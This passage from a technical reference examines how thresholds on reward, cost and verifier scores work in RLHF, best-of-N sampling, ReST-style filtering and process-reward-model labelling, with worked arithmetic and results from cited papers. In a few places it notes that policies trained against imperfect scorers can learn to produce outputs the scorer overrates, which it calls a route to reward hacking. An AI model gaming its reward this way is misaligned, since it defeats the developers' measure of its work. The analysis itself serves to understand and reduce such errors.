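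The two papers also differ on whether to keep the comparisons. Pandit and colleagues dropped them and trained their cost model as a plain classifier. When Dai and colleagues tried a safety classifier's raw output as the cost, it improved harmlessness much less than their combined model did. With their classifier, Pandit and colleagues got better results than Safe RLHF, but they also changed the training objective and leave separating the two effects to future work.

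### Limiting the average cost

Safe RLHF does not use its zero as a gate on single responses. Dai and colleagues first state the goal as maximizing helpfulness while every response to every prompt has a cost of at most 0. Reinforcement learning cannot easily guarantee that, so they replace it with a condition on the average:

average cost + d ≤ 0

where d is a safety margin that the developer chooses. Training maximizes the average helpfulness reward minus λ times the average cost. The weight λ, a Lagrange multiplier, rises while the policy breaks the limit and falls once the policy meets it.

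An average can hide individual violations. If nine responses have a cost of −2 and one has a cost of +10, the average is −0.8 and the policy meets the limit, although one response in ten is clearly harmful. Training can offset the cost of that response by lowering the costs of others that were already harmless. A larger margin reduces this offsetting but doesn't eliminate it.

In Safe RLHF, the reward at any point in training is the response's helpfulness score minus λ times its cost, so a small scoring error near zero changes the reward only a little, whereas in Llama 2 it could multiply the reward by 13. Adjusting λ during training also worked better than keeping it constant. Dai and colleagues tried seven constant weights between 0.01 and 100. The extreme values improved one goal at the expense of the other, and even the moderate ones did worse than Safe RLHF. Over three rounds of Safe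 RLHF, the share of responses to the evaluation prompts that crowdworkers judged harmful fell from 53.1% to 2.5%. That drop reflects the whole pipeline, including the new red-teaming data, not the constraint alone.

Two successors from 2025 change how training enforces the limit, but both still apply it to the average. Pandit and colleagues replace the moving weight with a fixed penalty:

average reward − λ × max(average cost − limit, 0)

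The penalty is zero while the policy stays within the limit. With a large enough penalty weight λ, the best policy provably exceeds the limit by no more than a chosen small amount. The method enforces safety in expectation rather than for each response because, according to the paper, limiting every possible response would make optimization brittle. Setting λ to 30 brought all the responses in one test below the harm threshold, but many harmless responses became much less helpful.

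Pandit and colleagues use a cost that is a probability between 0 and 1. If the probabilities are calibrated, the average cost is the expected share of harmful responses, so limiting the average to 0.02 means that 2% may be harmful. A limit of 0.5, the natural border for classifying a single response, would allow half of all responses to be harmful. They do penalize responses individually at a later stage, when the finished policy generates several candidates and a rule picks the best. Each candidate loses reward according to how far its own cost exceeds the limit.

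The other successor adds a statistical test. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, split the prompts into two sets. They train the policy on the first set with a deliberately pessimistic requirement that the average cost plus a multiple of its standard deviation stay within a limit. On the second set, they compute an upper confidence bound for the trained policy's average cost. If the bound is within the limit, the algorithm returns the policy; otherwise it returns "No Solution Found". The developer chooses how often the algorithm may return a policy whose true average cost is over the limit.

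With that tolerance at 10%, none of 30 trials returned such a policy. If the trials are independent, that is just enough to put the true rate below 10% with 95% confidence. In another experiment, Chittepu and colleagues tried five increasingly strict limits, from 0 down to −12. Their method met all five, while Safe RLHF's training method missed the two strictest, though each comparison rests on a single run. The guarantee also assumes that users' prompts resemble those in the test.

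Their cost model, however, learns only from comparisons. Chittepu and colleagues deliberately removed the label terms and used the same cost model for both methods, so neither method had an anchored zero. By the shift argument above, adding 5 to every cost would leave the training loss unchanged, but it could change the result for a passing policy to "No Solution Found". The test gives high confidence that the average cost is below a certain number, but nothing in the training data makes that number the boundary between harmful and harmless responses.

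### Letting annotators reject every response

Safe RLHF needs a separate label for each response. Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, instead add one option to the comparison itself. The annotator picks the best response or rejects them all. Their model of this choice comes from economics. Each response has a score R, rejecting everything has a score of 0, random noise is added to each, and the annotator takes the option with the highest total. With a standard form of noise, the probabilities are

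P(response i) = e^(Rᵢ) / (1 + sum of e^R over all responses)

P(reject all) = 1 / (1 + sum of e^R over all responses)

The 1 in the denominator is e⁰, because the rejection option has a score of 0. Suppose two responses score 1 and −1. The model predicts that annotators choose the first 67% of the time, choose the second 9% of the time and reject both 24% of the time. Adding 1 to both scores changes these figures to 79%, 11% and 11%. The model still predicts that annotators choose the first response about seven times as often as the second, but they now reject both less than half as often as before. Data that include rejections can therefore reveal a shift in scores that ordinary comparisons cannot detect.

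A score of 0 means that annotators are as likely to choose the response as to reject all the responses. Rho and Lee let the standard behind that choice vary by prompt, since people may tolerate small errors in a story but not in a factual answer. The model learns only how far each response is above or below the standard, without estimating the standard separately.

The zero is correct only if the data keep the natural share of rejections. Suppose annotators reject both responses in 10% of cases, and a developer resamples the data so that rejections make up half. By Rho and Lee's formula, every learned score then drops by ln 9, or about 2.2. A response that people prefer to rejection by odds of 7 to 1 would get a negative score. A developer who knows both shares can add the 2.2 back, as when correcting for a changed base rate. Some developers have discarded the rejections. Rho and Lee point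 out that annotators of HelpSteer2-Preference, a public dataset, could mark both responses as invalid, but its creators removed those examples before training.

Rho and Lee use the zero to decide when to stop sampling. In ordinary best-of-N sampling, the policy writes N responses and the system returns the one with the highest score. On a hard prompt all N may be unacceptable, and a larger N gives more chances for one of them to get a positive score by mistake. Their alternative splits the N responses into batches:

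1. The policy generates a batch, for instance 16 of a total of 32.
2. The reward model scores the batch, and the system keeps the best response so far.
3. If that response beats the current cut, the system returns it and stops.
4. Otherwise the policy generates the next batch. If none is left, the system returns the best response or declines to answer.

The cut stays at 0 when the goal is speed, but rises with the number of responses sampled when the goal is reliability. Rho and Lee set the rising cut by collecting scores on hard prompts, where the reward model rates hardly any response above 0. If 99.5% of those scores are negative, a single response has a 0.5% chance of passing a cut at 0, but the best of 32 has a 15% chance. They raise the cut until the best of N responses also has only a 0.5% chance of passing. In their experiment, this gave cuts of 0.60 for 16 responses and 0.75 for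 32. The procedure uses no human labels on the hard prompts, so if the reward model's zero is wrong, the rising cut will be wrong too.

The experiment used a small language model that continued movie reviews, and a response was acceptable if a sentiment classifier rated it as positive. As N rose from 1 to 32, ordinary sampling returned better responses on average, but the number of unacceptable responses with a positive score doubled from 104 to 210. The batch method, with two batches of 16, gave these results:

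| Method | Acceptable, accepted | Acceptable, rejected | Unacceptable, accepted | Unacceptable, rejected | H | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary best of 32, cut at 0 | 1,539 | 74 | 210 | 177 | 95% | 54% |
| Two batches, cut at 0 | 1,510 | 73 | 225 | 192 | 95% | 54% |
| Two batches, rising cut | 1,053 | 548 | 63 | 336 | 66% | 16% |

Each row adds up to 2,000, although Rho and Lee describe a test on 1,000 prompts. With the cut at 0, batches reduced the average time from 8.0 to 6.2 seconds and left the error rates almost unchanged. The rising cut removed 70% of the false positives, the result Rho and Lee emphasize, but mainly by being stricter. Under the equal-spread normal model, d′ is about 1.6 for ordinary sampling and 1.4 with the rising cut, so the method did not get better at distinguishing good responses from bad. It avoided 147 false positives but rejected 474 more acceptable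 responses, which is worthwhile only if a false positive is more than about three times as bad as a miss.

The test was also easy, because the annotators were simulated with the same kind of noise that the reward model assumes, and the rejection option had the same score on every prompt. It doesn't show whether people reject responses consistently, or whether the method can learn standards that differ between prompts.

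### Errors that a new cut repairs

Scores can still become inaccurate after training anchors the zero. Suppose a scorer outputs the log odds that a response is acceptable, and the developer wants to accept responses with at least a 75% chance of being acceptable. The threshold is then a score of 1.1.

If a scoring error keeps the responses in the same order, moving the cut can restore every decision. For example, if the original cut is 1.1 and the scorer adds 0.5 to every response's log odds, moving the cut to 1.6 restores the decisions. If the scorer instead doubles all the log odds, a cut of 2.2 restores them.

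Suppose the scorer adds 1 to long responses and nothing to short ones. At a cut of 1.1, it accepts long responses with as little as a 52% chance of being acceptable. At 2.1, it treats long responses correctly but rejects short ones with up to an 89% chance. No single cut can correct an error that depends on a response's content, because the scorer has put some responses in the wrong order. A single cut for all prompts also cannot correct the prompt offsets discussed earlier, but a separate cut for each prompt can, if the developer has enough labelled responses to find it.

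*VLAW* (Guo, Lee and colleagues, 2026) shows how much moving the threshold can achieve. The study improved a robot's control policy using a model that generates video of what would happen if the robot took certain actions. In each round, the policy attempted each task, such as stacking blocks, 500 times inside these generated videos. The vision-language model Qwen3-VL-4B judged whether each attempt had succeeded based on 16 frames, and the policy then trained to imitate the attempts it judged successful.

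The judge said yes too often, even though Guo and colleagues had fine-tuned it on real attempts with known outcomes. They therefore stopped using its direct answer and read off the probability it gave to the word "yes", accepting an attempt only if this was above 0.8. They compared both rules with human labels on 40 attempts:

| Human label | Direct answer: success | Direct answer: failure | "Yes" above 0.8: success | "Yes" above 0.8: failure |
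|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 15 | 7 | 10 | 12 |
| Failure | 8 | 10 | 2 | 16 |

The higher cut reduced the share of failures accepted (F) from 44% to 11% and the share of successes accepted (H) from 68% to 45%. Total errors only fell from 15 to 14, so the case for 0.8 depends on how much each kind of error matters. As in other filtering, a high cut is better here because the video model can easily replace a missed success. If the 500 generated attempts had the same mix as the 40, the direct answer would keep about 288 of them, including 100 failures, while the cut at 0.8 would keep 150, including 25 failures.

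Forty attempts are too few to estimate these rates precisely. The 95% confidence interval for the 11% rate runs from about 1% to 35%. The higher cut dropped 11 of the 23 attempts that the judge had accepted, including six of the eight false positives. Dropping 11 at random would remove at least six of the eight about 7% of the time, so the evidence that the judge's probability carries extra information is suggestive but weak. The robot's average success rate rose from 46% to 87% over two rounds, compared with 75% for a method that imitated only real successes. Guo and colleagues did not train a policy on the direct answers, so it is unknown how much of the gain came from the cut.

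Developers can also set a cut without giving zero any meaning. *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* (2024) describes agents that follow written instructions and earn a reward when a model finds that their behaviour matches the text. The method sets the cut at a quantile of observed similarity scores, chosen so that a set share of true matches, say 90%, will pass. Shifting or stretching all the scores doesn't change which behaviours pass, because the quantile moves with them. But the rule fixes only the hit rate H and doesn't control the false-positive rate F, although the paper's experiments found false positives more damaging than misses. The 90% is also only an average across prompts. In the first example, a cut that accepts 90% of good responses overall accepts 99% of them on prompt A and 81% on prompt B. It also accepts 81% of the bad responses on A and 27% on B.

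### Errors that no cut repairs

The cost model from Safe RLHF seems to make content-dependent errors. Pandit and colleagues describe a novelist who asks how a character could pick a lock. The response says that this isn't realistic without a lockpick and suggests calling a locksmith. The cost model scored this harmless answer at 0.80, on the unsafe side, and also flagged a plain refusal that called social engineering dangerous and unethical. Pandit and colleagues attribute such errors to alarming words.

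A larger check used 1,000 responses from a Safe RLHF policy. The old cost model passed only 94, of which human experts judged 86 safe. The new classifier passed 714 responses that the experts judged safe, so the old model's H, the share of safe responses it passed, was at most 12%. The old model also passed at least 2.8% of the unsafe responses. Under the equal-spread normal model, these two rates imply a d′ of at most about 0.7, so a more lenient cut would pass more safe responses, but any cut would make many errors. The test favoured the new classifier somewhat, since Pandit and colleagues had trained it on similar data, with many harmless responses that contain sensitive terms.

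Length can have a similar effect to alarming words. *OSReward* (2026) examines judges that decide from screenshots whether an AI agent has completed a task on a computer. On one benchmark, 88% of the judges' errors were false positives. For attempts longer than 16 steps, the false-positive rate rose from 0.20 to 0.37 and accuracy fell from 0.76 to 0.57. The judges saw only the last five screenshots, which cannot confirm that an agent carried out every part of a long task. A stricter threshold for long attempts would reduce false positives but also reject more real successes, because it would not supply the missing evidence. No judge improved steadily as the number of final screenshots it saw increased from 1 to 16. Such errors matter more once a policy trains against the judge, because the policy can learn to produce the kind of attempt that the judge overrates.

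## ReST and filtering training data with a rising threshold

The simplest way to train a policy with a reward model that accepts or rejects responses is to have the policy imitate the accepted ones. Google DeepMind's Reinforced Self-Training (ReST) is a method of this kind in which the threshold rises in steps. Gulcehre, Paine and colleagues (2023) tested it on machine translation in *Reinforced Self-Training (ReST) for Language Modeling*. A reward model called Metric X scored each translation against the source sentence, without using a human translation.

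### How the method works

1. The current policy writes many translations of each source sentence (100 each for German to English), and these join the original training data.
2. The reward model scores every translation.
3. The developer keeps the translations that score above a cut and fine-tunes the policy to imitate them.
4. The developer raises the cut and fine-tunes again on what is left of the same batch, at a lower learning rate because models overfit small datasets quickly.
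5. After several such steps, the latest policy writes a new batch and the cycle starts again.

Gulcehre and colleagues rescaled scores to between 0 and 1 and took their thresholds from the sequence 0, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 0.95, 0.99. A threshold of 0 keeps every example. The first threshold above 0 has to exceed the average reward of the current batch, which they measured at no more than 0.7. Every example the policy then learns from scores above the old average, so a policy that imitates them well must improve on that average.

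That argument doesn't require a threshold as high as the rule does, since any cut that removes the lowest scores raises the average of the rest. A higher average score also doesn't guarantee that most of the remaining responses are acceptable. In the hypothetical reward model from earlier, where one response in ten is acceptable, the average score is 0.15. A threshold just above 0.15 would satisfy the rule, but 81% of the resulting training set would be unacceptable.

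On German-to-English translation, supervised training on human translations gave an average reward of 70.9 out of 100. Adding the policy's own translations without filtering them raised the reward only to 71.9, while four filtering steps on the same batch raised it to 77.8, so most of the gain came from filtering. A second round of sampling raised the reward to 83.1. Online reinforcement learning, which keeps sampling from the policy as it changes, reached 71.6.

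These figures are all scores from the reward model that selected the training data. Human raters also preferred every ReST variant they judged to the supervised model, but they ranked the variants differently from the reward model. They rated one round of sampling best, although a second round raised the reward further. Gulcehre and colleagues suggest that the reward model becomes less reliable as the policy moves away from the translations it started with.

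### What a cut does to imitated data

If a share π of responses is acceptable, the cut accepts π × H acceptable responses and (1 − π) × F unacceptable ones. The odds that an accepted response is acceptable are therefore

π/(1 − π) × H/F

A policy that reproduced the accepted responses perfectly would have these odds of writing an acceptable response itself. Filtering followed by imitation multiplies the odds by H/F. This rule is the reference's own calculation, not a result from the ReST paper, and it assumes perfect imitation and a score whose meaning stays stable. For the invented reward model at a 10% base rate it gives:

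| Cut | H/F | Responses kept | Acceptable share of those kept | Samples needed to keep 1,300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 3.4 | 28% | 27% | about 4,600 |
| 1.5 | 7.5 | 11% | 45% | about 11,800 |
| 2.25 | 18.5 | 3.4% | 67% | about 38,600 |

In this model H/F keeps growing as the threshold rises, so a developer who considered only purity would never stop raising the threshold. The limit has to come from the amount of sampling required or from something the rule leaves out.

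The rule also shows why a fixed cut may stop working. If the policy copied the accepted responses exactly, all its new responses would score above the cut, so applying it again would remove nothing. If the policy instead learned to write acceptable responses more often, with scores spread as widely as before, each round would multiply the odds of an acceptable response again. Three rounds at a cut of 0.75 would raise the acceptable share from 10% to 27%, then 56%, then 82%.

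Real policies fall well short of copying their training data perfectly. In the German-to-English experiment, the last of the four filtering steps used a threshold of at least 0.95, but the resulting policy averaged 0.78 on new sentences. The rule is therefore a better guide to the contents of the training set than to the policy's performance.

### Experiments that vary the filter

How much does the acceptable share of the training set matter? Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Verifier is the Curriculum*, measured this directly. They trained a small language model on 1,300 of its own solutions to programming problems and changed only the share that passed every test. The gain in accuracy on new problems was close to proportional to that share:

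| Share of training solutions that were correct | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| 100% | 7.39 |
| 87.5% | 6.32 |
| 75% | 5.37 |
| 50% | 3.59 |
| 25% | 1.89 |

If the same proportion held for the invented reward model, raising the threshold from 0.75 to 2.25 would increase the gain about two and a half times but require more than eight times as much sampling.

In a separate comparison, Zhou and colleagues filled the 1,300 places using three different filters. Training on solutions that passed all tests raised accuracy by 5.15 points. Solutions that passed at least half the tests, but not all, raised it by 2.11 points, and solutions that only had valid syntax lowered it by 0.10. Unlike an ordinary lenient threshold, the middle filter excluded every fully correct solution. When the researchers included those solutions, the strict filter's lead shrank to 0.98 points.

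Rejecting correct solutions hurt accuracy much less than accepting incorrect ones. Hiding three quarters of the correct solutions to each problem lowered accuracy by 0.03 points, while making a quarter of the training set incorrect lowered it by 1.58. This supports a high threshold for filtering, as long as enough correct solutions remain to fill the training set. The experiment hid the same share of correct solutions on every problem, so it does not test a scorer that consistently rejects one kind of good answer. The result also does not carry over to GRPO, which pushes the policy away from correct solutions that the verifier wrongly fails.

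The benefit of a stricter filter can take several rounds of training to appear. Zhang (2026), in *Reliable Self-Improvement Training by Verifying Reasoning, Not Just Answers*, trained a model on its own solutions to grade-school math problems. One filter kept the 78% of solutions with a correct final answer. A stricter one also checked the arithmetic and the consistency of the steps, and kept 52%. After one round, the looser filter was slightly ahead, with 84.8% accuracy against 84.2%. After five rounds, the stricter filter was ahead, with 91.0% against 85.8%. Five rounds of training without a filter lowered accuracy from 80.5% to 73.2%.

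Zhang attributes the difference to "lucky guesses", which reach the right answer through faulty reasoning. The extra checks rely on simple pattern matching, so they probably rejected some sound solutions too. They also used new evidence about each solution, so the comparison shows the value of a better filter as well as a stricter one.

### What a strict cut costs

The most obvious drawback of a higher threshold is that it leaves less training data, though a small training set can still help. In another experiment, Zhou and colleagues trained a model to write complete video games and kept only those that launched without errors. Adding 67 such games to the training data raised the launch rate on new types of game from 8.8% to 13.6%, and adding only 8 raised it to 11.3%.

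A strict cut also shifts the training data toward easy prompts. Suppose half the prompts are easy, with 50% of responses acceptable, and half are hard, with 2% acceptable. With the invented reward model, responses to hard prompts make up 32% of the training set at a cut of 0.75 but only 12% at 2.25. At the higher cut, only 27% of the responses that pass for hard prompts are acceptable, compared with 95% for easy prompts.

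Gulcehre and colleagues recognized that a single threshold could leave hard sentences with no training data, so they also tried keeping a fixed top percentage of each sentence's translations. Rewards rose as this filter tightened, then began to level off once it kept only the top 10%. Overall, the results were similar to those from a single threshold. In the two-prompt example, keeping the top 10% for each prompt means hard prompts make up half the training set, but only 11% of the responses kept for them are acceptable, so a developer with a weak scorer has to choose between keeping hard prompts in the data and keeping the data clean.

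Sampling more responses to hard prompts doesn't solve this because, as in best-of-N sampling, each extra response is another chance for a wrong one to pass. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) points out that heavy sampling makes wrong responses more likely to enter the training data.

Raising the threshold can also reduce variety. Suppose a fifth of acceptable responses are unusual and score 0.75 on average, while the rest average 1.5. The unusual ones make up 14% of the acceptable responses that pass a threshold of 0.75, but 7% of those that pass a threshold of 2.25. A policy that imitates the accepted set will therefore produce fewer of them.

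*B-STaR* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) reports a loss of this kind in competition mathematics. Repeated training on solutions with correct answers raised accuracy on a single attempt to 23.0%, from 17.0% for ordinary supervised training, but lowered the share of problems solved at least once in 32 attempts from 60.8% to 57.2%. That share was 62.6% when the filter also used a reward model that scored reasoning steps. What the score measures can therefore affect variety more than how much the filter rejects.

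Finally, a high threshold favors responses that the reward model overrated, since some pass only because of that error. Gulcehre and colleagues found that Metric X's scores varied much more for translations that people rated poorly than for those they rated well. They suspect this is because the reward model had trained mostly on good translations. Metric X also sometimes gave a translation a higher score when they simply repeated the sentence.

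Such uneven spreads limit how high H/F can go. In the earlier example where unacceptable scores had a standard deviation of 1.5, H/F peaks at about 3.4 near a cut of 2.2. It falls to 2 at a cut of 3.75, and at 4.5 it is exactly 1, so the filter does no better than keeping responses at random. A policy that imitates the responses kept then learns whatever gave the unacceptable ones high scores, which is one route to reward hacking.

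### Whether the cut should rise or fall

ReST raises its threshold, but the formula for the best threshold gives a lower value as a policy improves. In the earlier example, the best threshold falls from 2.21 to 0.75 as the share of acceptable responses grows from one in ten to half.

Zeng and colleagues came closer to the formula's answer by choosing the cut again for each new batch. They gave every candidate cut a "balance score", which for each prompt is

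min(correct responses kept / target number, 1) × (correct responses kept / all responses kept)

and then averaged over prompts. Only distinct correct responses count. The first factor penalizes a cut that keeps too few of them, and the second penalizes impurity. The cap at 1 stops easy prompts from dominating the choice. With a target of six, keeping two responses that are both correct scores 0.33, keeping 64 of which 16 are correct scores 0.25, and keeping eight of which six are correct scores 0.75.

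The best threshold in the mathematics experiment started at 0, moved down to −0.1 after the first round, and stayed there. This is weak evidence for loosening the threshold, because −0.1 was only one step away on a grid from −1 to 1. In a finer search, the best threshold fell from −0.02 to −0.15 and then rose to −0.06. Adjusting only the threshold raised accuracy on competition problems from 23.2% to 24.6%. Adjusting only the sampling temperature raised it to 25.0%, and adjusting both raised it to 27.8%.

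The two methods conflict less than they seem to. A math answer is right or wrong however good the policy becomes, so as correct answers become common, a strict filter discards more of them while barely raising the share of kept answers that are correct. A translation can nearly always be improved, and ReST in effect raises the standard for an acceptable translation as it raises the threshold. ReST also raises its threshold while reusing one batch, whereas Zeng and colleagues reset theirs for new batches from a better policy.

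*CoVerRL* (2026) tried a constant confidence threshold in training without answer labels. The threshold removed unreliable examples early on but helped less later, because the distribution of scores had shifted.

Filtering cannot provide more information than the verifier has, however the threshold is scheduled. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025) repeatedly retrained an image generator on its own filtered pictures of handwritten digits. When the generator started from a few thousand real images, filtering improved it at first and then kept it stable. When it started from all 60,000, filtering did not improve it but did prevent the collapse that occurred without a filter.

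There is little published evidence on where to set the threshold. Lambert notes that practical details of this kind of training, including how to choose the prompts and the reward model, are not well documented.

### Cuts that select prompts

A filter can also discard whole prompts before the responses are judged. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *R3S*, used such a filter while training models to reason in languages other than English. The model translated an English math problem, then tried to solve the translation, reasoning in English. A translation scored 1 if at least one of six attempts succeeded, and 0 otherwise. A 0 could mean either that the translation was bad or that the problem was too hard, so they used only problems that the model could solve in the original English at least a certain share of the time.

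They tried several values of this solvability cut on a model with 1.7 billion parameters. Accuracy here means the share of answers that were correct and in the right language:

| Minimum share solved in English | Correct translations given 0 | Incorrect translations given 1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 31.3% | 5.3% | 44.1% |
| 1/6 | 9.3% | 3.1% | 46.6% |
| 1/3 | 5.2% | 2.2% | 47.4% |
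| 1/2 | 3.8% | 2.0% | 45.3% |

Both kinds of reward error kept falling as the filter tightened, but accuracy peaked at one third and dropped at one half. Liu and colleagues attribute the drop to the loss of training problems.

The table probably overstates what the filter adds. The 44.1% matches a baseline that also lacked the method's other component, which gives the model a hint when all its attempts in the target language fail. With hints but no filter, accuracy was 46.5%. Compared with that, cutting one third adds 0.9 points, cutting one sixth adds almost nothing, and cutting one half lowers accuracy.

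Liu and colleagues kept training the model on every problem in English, including the excluded ones, and the share that passed the one-third cut rose from about 59% to 85%. More problems therefore pass a fixed cut on solvability as the policy improves.

*ReST-RL* (Zhoubian, Zhang and Tang, 2025) combined both kinds of cut for programming problems. It dropped prompts on which the policy's solutions all earned similar rewards, and it selected high-scoring solutions. The policy then wrote its own continuations from the opening lines of the selected solutions and was trained on the results with GRPO, rather than imitating the selected solutions.

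The position of either cut made little difference. With the response cut at 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, the test scores were 0.134, 0.138 and 0.140. With the cut on the spread of rewards at 0, 0.05 and 0.2, they were 0.139, 0.140 and 0.133. Both ranges are smaller than the standard deviation of 0.008 between repeated runs in the paper's main experiment. One possible reason is that wrongly accepting a solution does less harm here, because the policy rewrites the solution's ending and receives a new reward for the outcome.

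## Labelling reasoning steps as right or wrong for process reward models

A filter that checks only final answers accepts solutions that reach the right answer through faulty reasoning. A process reward model is meant to catch these by scoring each step. Developers use the scores to choose among finished solutions, to guide a search, or as rewards in reinforcement learning. Training such a model requires a label for every step, and human labels are expensive. Developers usually instead sample several continuations from each step, count how many reach the correct answer, and label the step right if the count meets a threshold. The choice of threshold therefore affects the reward model before any policy trains on its scores.

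### How a count becomes a label

Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, describe how Alibaba's Qwen team labelled solutions to about 500,000 math problems with known answers:

1. Language models write six to eight solutions to each problem, and the team splits each solution into steps.
2. From the end of each step, a model writes eight independent continuations, each running through to a final answer.
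3. The team counts how many of the eight reach the right answer.
4. A hard label is 1 if the count reaches the cut and 0 if it does not. A soft label is the share of successes, such as 3/8.

The team also deleted every step after the first one labelled 0, because the validity of later steps does not matter once an error has occurred.

The count of successes estimates the chance that one particular model will reach the right answer from this step. It is only an indirect measure of whether the step is correct, because a strong model may recover from a wrong step and a weak one may fail after a correct step. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) notes that researchers use the term "process reward model" both for models that estimate whether a step is correct and for models that estimate the chance of eventual success. A model meant to estimate the chance of success can use the share of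 successes as its label, with no threshold, but if the aim is to judge correctness, someone has to decide how many successes are enough.

### Why the most lenient cut worked best

Zhang and colleagues tested thresholds from 1/8 to 7/8, in steps of 1/8, on 3 million training samples. They evaluated the resulting reward models in two ways. In best-of-8, the reward model picks one of eight solutions to each problem, and the score is the share of picks with the right final answer. In ProcessBench, the reward model must find the first wrong step in a solution or report that there is none. The score, F1, is the harmonic mean of its accuracy on flawed solutions and on correct ones. Performance on both tests fell as the threshold rose, and the best rule was the most lenient one, which labels a step wrong only if all eight continuations fail.

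Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models*, found the same order with 16 continuations per step, on problems that include images. They trained two base models and measured F1 at detecting wrong steps:

| Successes required out of 16 | InternVL2.5-8B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65.1 | 65.6 |
| 2 | 64.3 | 65.3 |
| 3 | 63.0 | 62.7 |
| No cut (soft labels) | 61.5 | 62.2 |

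Raising the threshold from one success to two lowers performance by less than a point. *VisualPRM* (2025), which introduced an earlier version of the same training data, also reports that raising the threshold lowered both step-level and best-of-8 scores.

Some binomial arithmetic, which is the reference's own, suggests why. Suppose continuations succeed 30% of the time from a correct step and 10% of the time from a wrong one. With eight continuations, the cuts give these errors:

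| Successes required out of 8 | Correct steps rejected | Wrong steps accepted | Steps mislabelled if half are correct | Steps mislabelled if 90% are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 57% | 31% | 11% |
| 2 | 26% | 19% | 22% | 25% |
| 3 | 55% | 4% | 29% | 50% |

The lenient cut accepts most of the wrong steps, and it would be the worst of the three if right and wrong steps were equally common. It produces the fewest errors when more than about two thirds of steps are correct, and the share in training data is usually far higher. In the dataset that Li and colleagues used, only 3.6% of steps had no success in 16 attempts, and the average success rate was 86%. The base-rate rule therefore gives a low cut here.

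False rejections also accumulate over a solution. If a correct solution has ten steps, each with a 30% success rate, the lenient cut labels at least one step as wrong 45% of the time. If three successes are required, this happens almost every time, and the Qwen team's deletion rule then removes the rest of the solution from the training data.

The best cut in the Qwen sweep was also the lowest that eight continuations allow, so a still more lenient one might have done better. Sampling more continuations provides one. As Li and colleagues note, a step with success rate r gets at least one success in N attempts with probability

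1 − (1 − r)^N

On a hard problem, a correct step might lead to the right answer only 5% of the time. The lenient cut, which requires at least one success, rejects 66% of such steps with eight continuations but only 19% with 32. With 32, it also accepts 97% of wrong steps that still lead to the right answer 10% of the time. A developer who adds continuations to get better estimates but keeps the "at least one success" rule therefore also lowers the threshold.

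### Comparison with human and judge labels

Zhang and colleagues compared reward models trained on different kinds of labels. They got one set of labels by prompting a large language model to judge each step directly, and took another from PRM800K, a public dataset labelled by people.

| Source of labels | Training samples | Best-of-8 accuracy | ProcessBench F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuations, public Math-Shepherd data | 440,000 | 64.3 | 28.9 |
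| Continuations, Qwen data | 860,000 | 65.9 | 40.1 |
| Judge, same Qwen data | 860,000 | 65.3 | 46.5 |
| People, PRM800K | 264,000 | 64.9 | 56.5 |

Human labels gave by far the best error detection with the least data. The differences in Best-of-8 were small, and all four models scored below 66.2, the score from taking the most common answer among the eight solutions. Best-of-8 checks only the final answer, so a reward model isn't penalized for giving a lucky guess a high score.

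The continuation labels do worse on harder problems. On grade-school problems, the model trained on the Qwen team's counts had the best F1 of the four, 74.0 against 68.2 for the model trained on human labels. On Olympiad problems, it marked an error in 59% of the fully correct solutions, compared with 13% for the human-label model. This fits the arithmetic above, where even the lenient cut rejects most correct steps on problems the completing model rarely solves.

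Continuation labels also miss wrong steps in solutions whose final answer is right. Across four sets of such solutions, a Qwen model trained on the Math-Shepherd data found the error 3.8% of the time on average, compared with 38.2% for the same base model trained on human labels.

To fix this, the Qwen team kept only solutions for which the judge and the counts gave the same location for the first error. This filter kept about 40% of the 860,000 samples, and the resulting model detected errors about as well as one trained on all the judge's labels. With more data and the same filter, the team's released 7-billion-parameter model reached an F1 of 73.5 and a Best-of-8 accuracy of 67.6.

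### Hard and soft labels

Soft labels avoid the need to choose a threshold, but they gave no advantage in the Qwen experiments. Hard and soft labels performed about equally well on the 3 million unfiltered samples. After the agreement filter reduced these to 1.5 million, hard labels were clearly better on both tests. Zhang and colleagues argue that a step is either correct or not, so a soft label below 1 on a correct step blurs the distinction. They add that eight continuations give only a rough estimate of the success rate.

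The filter may explain why the gap appeared only afterwards. If three of eight continuations succeed and the judge also approves the step, the step is very probably correct, so 1 is a better target than 0.375. The difference in loss functions may also have contributed to the gap, because the team trained on hard labels with cross-entropy and on soft labels with squared error.

*From Static to Dynamic* (2025) instead keeps soft labels, on the grounds that uncertain estimates near 0.5 then have less influence on training. This is true when the model's own score is also near 0.5. But if the model scores a correct step at 0.9, a target of 0.5 pulls the score down more strongly than a target of 1 would push it up.

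The threshold used to label steps also affects where to set the threshold on the finished model's scores. Suppose one model learns perfectly from hard labels that require one success in 16, and another learns perfectly from soft labels. By the formula above, the hard-label model gives a score of 0.8 to a step with a success rate of about 10%, while the soft-label model gives that score only to a step with a success rate of 80%. *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (2026) counts a step as correct if its score is above 0.8, for every model it compares. With that threshold, the soft-label model would reject many more correct steps, even though both models rank all steps in the same order and so separate right from wrong equally well. Some of the apparent weakness of soft labels may therefore come from the threshold used in testing.

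### Adjusting the count to the problem

A fixed count is too strict on hard problems and too lax on easy ones. A single cut on reward scores has a similar problem when the scores have a different offset for each prompt. To account for difficulty, *GenPRM* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) divides the success rate after a step by the rate before it, and labels the step correct if the ratio is at least 0.8. A step that lowers the success rate from 50% to 10% fails, although it would nearly always pass the lenient cut. A step that keeps the success rate on a hard problem at 5% has a ratio of 1 and passes, if the estimates are accurate.

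Average F1 on ProcessBench was 73.2 with the lenient cut. With ratio cuts of 0.5, 0.8 and 1.0, it was 73.5, 75.2 and 72.3. Sampling noise can explain the drop at 1.0. If a step leaves the success rate unchanged at 50% and each estimate uses 64 continuations, the measured ratio reaches 1.0 about 54% of the time and 0.8 about 90% of the time.

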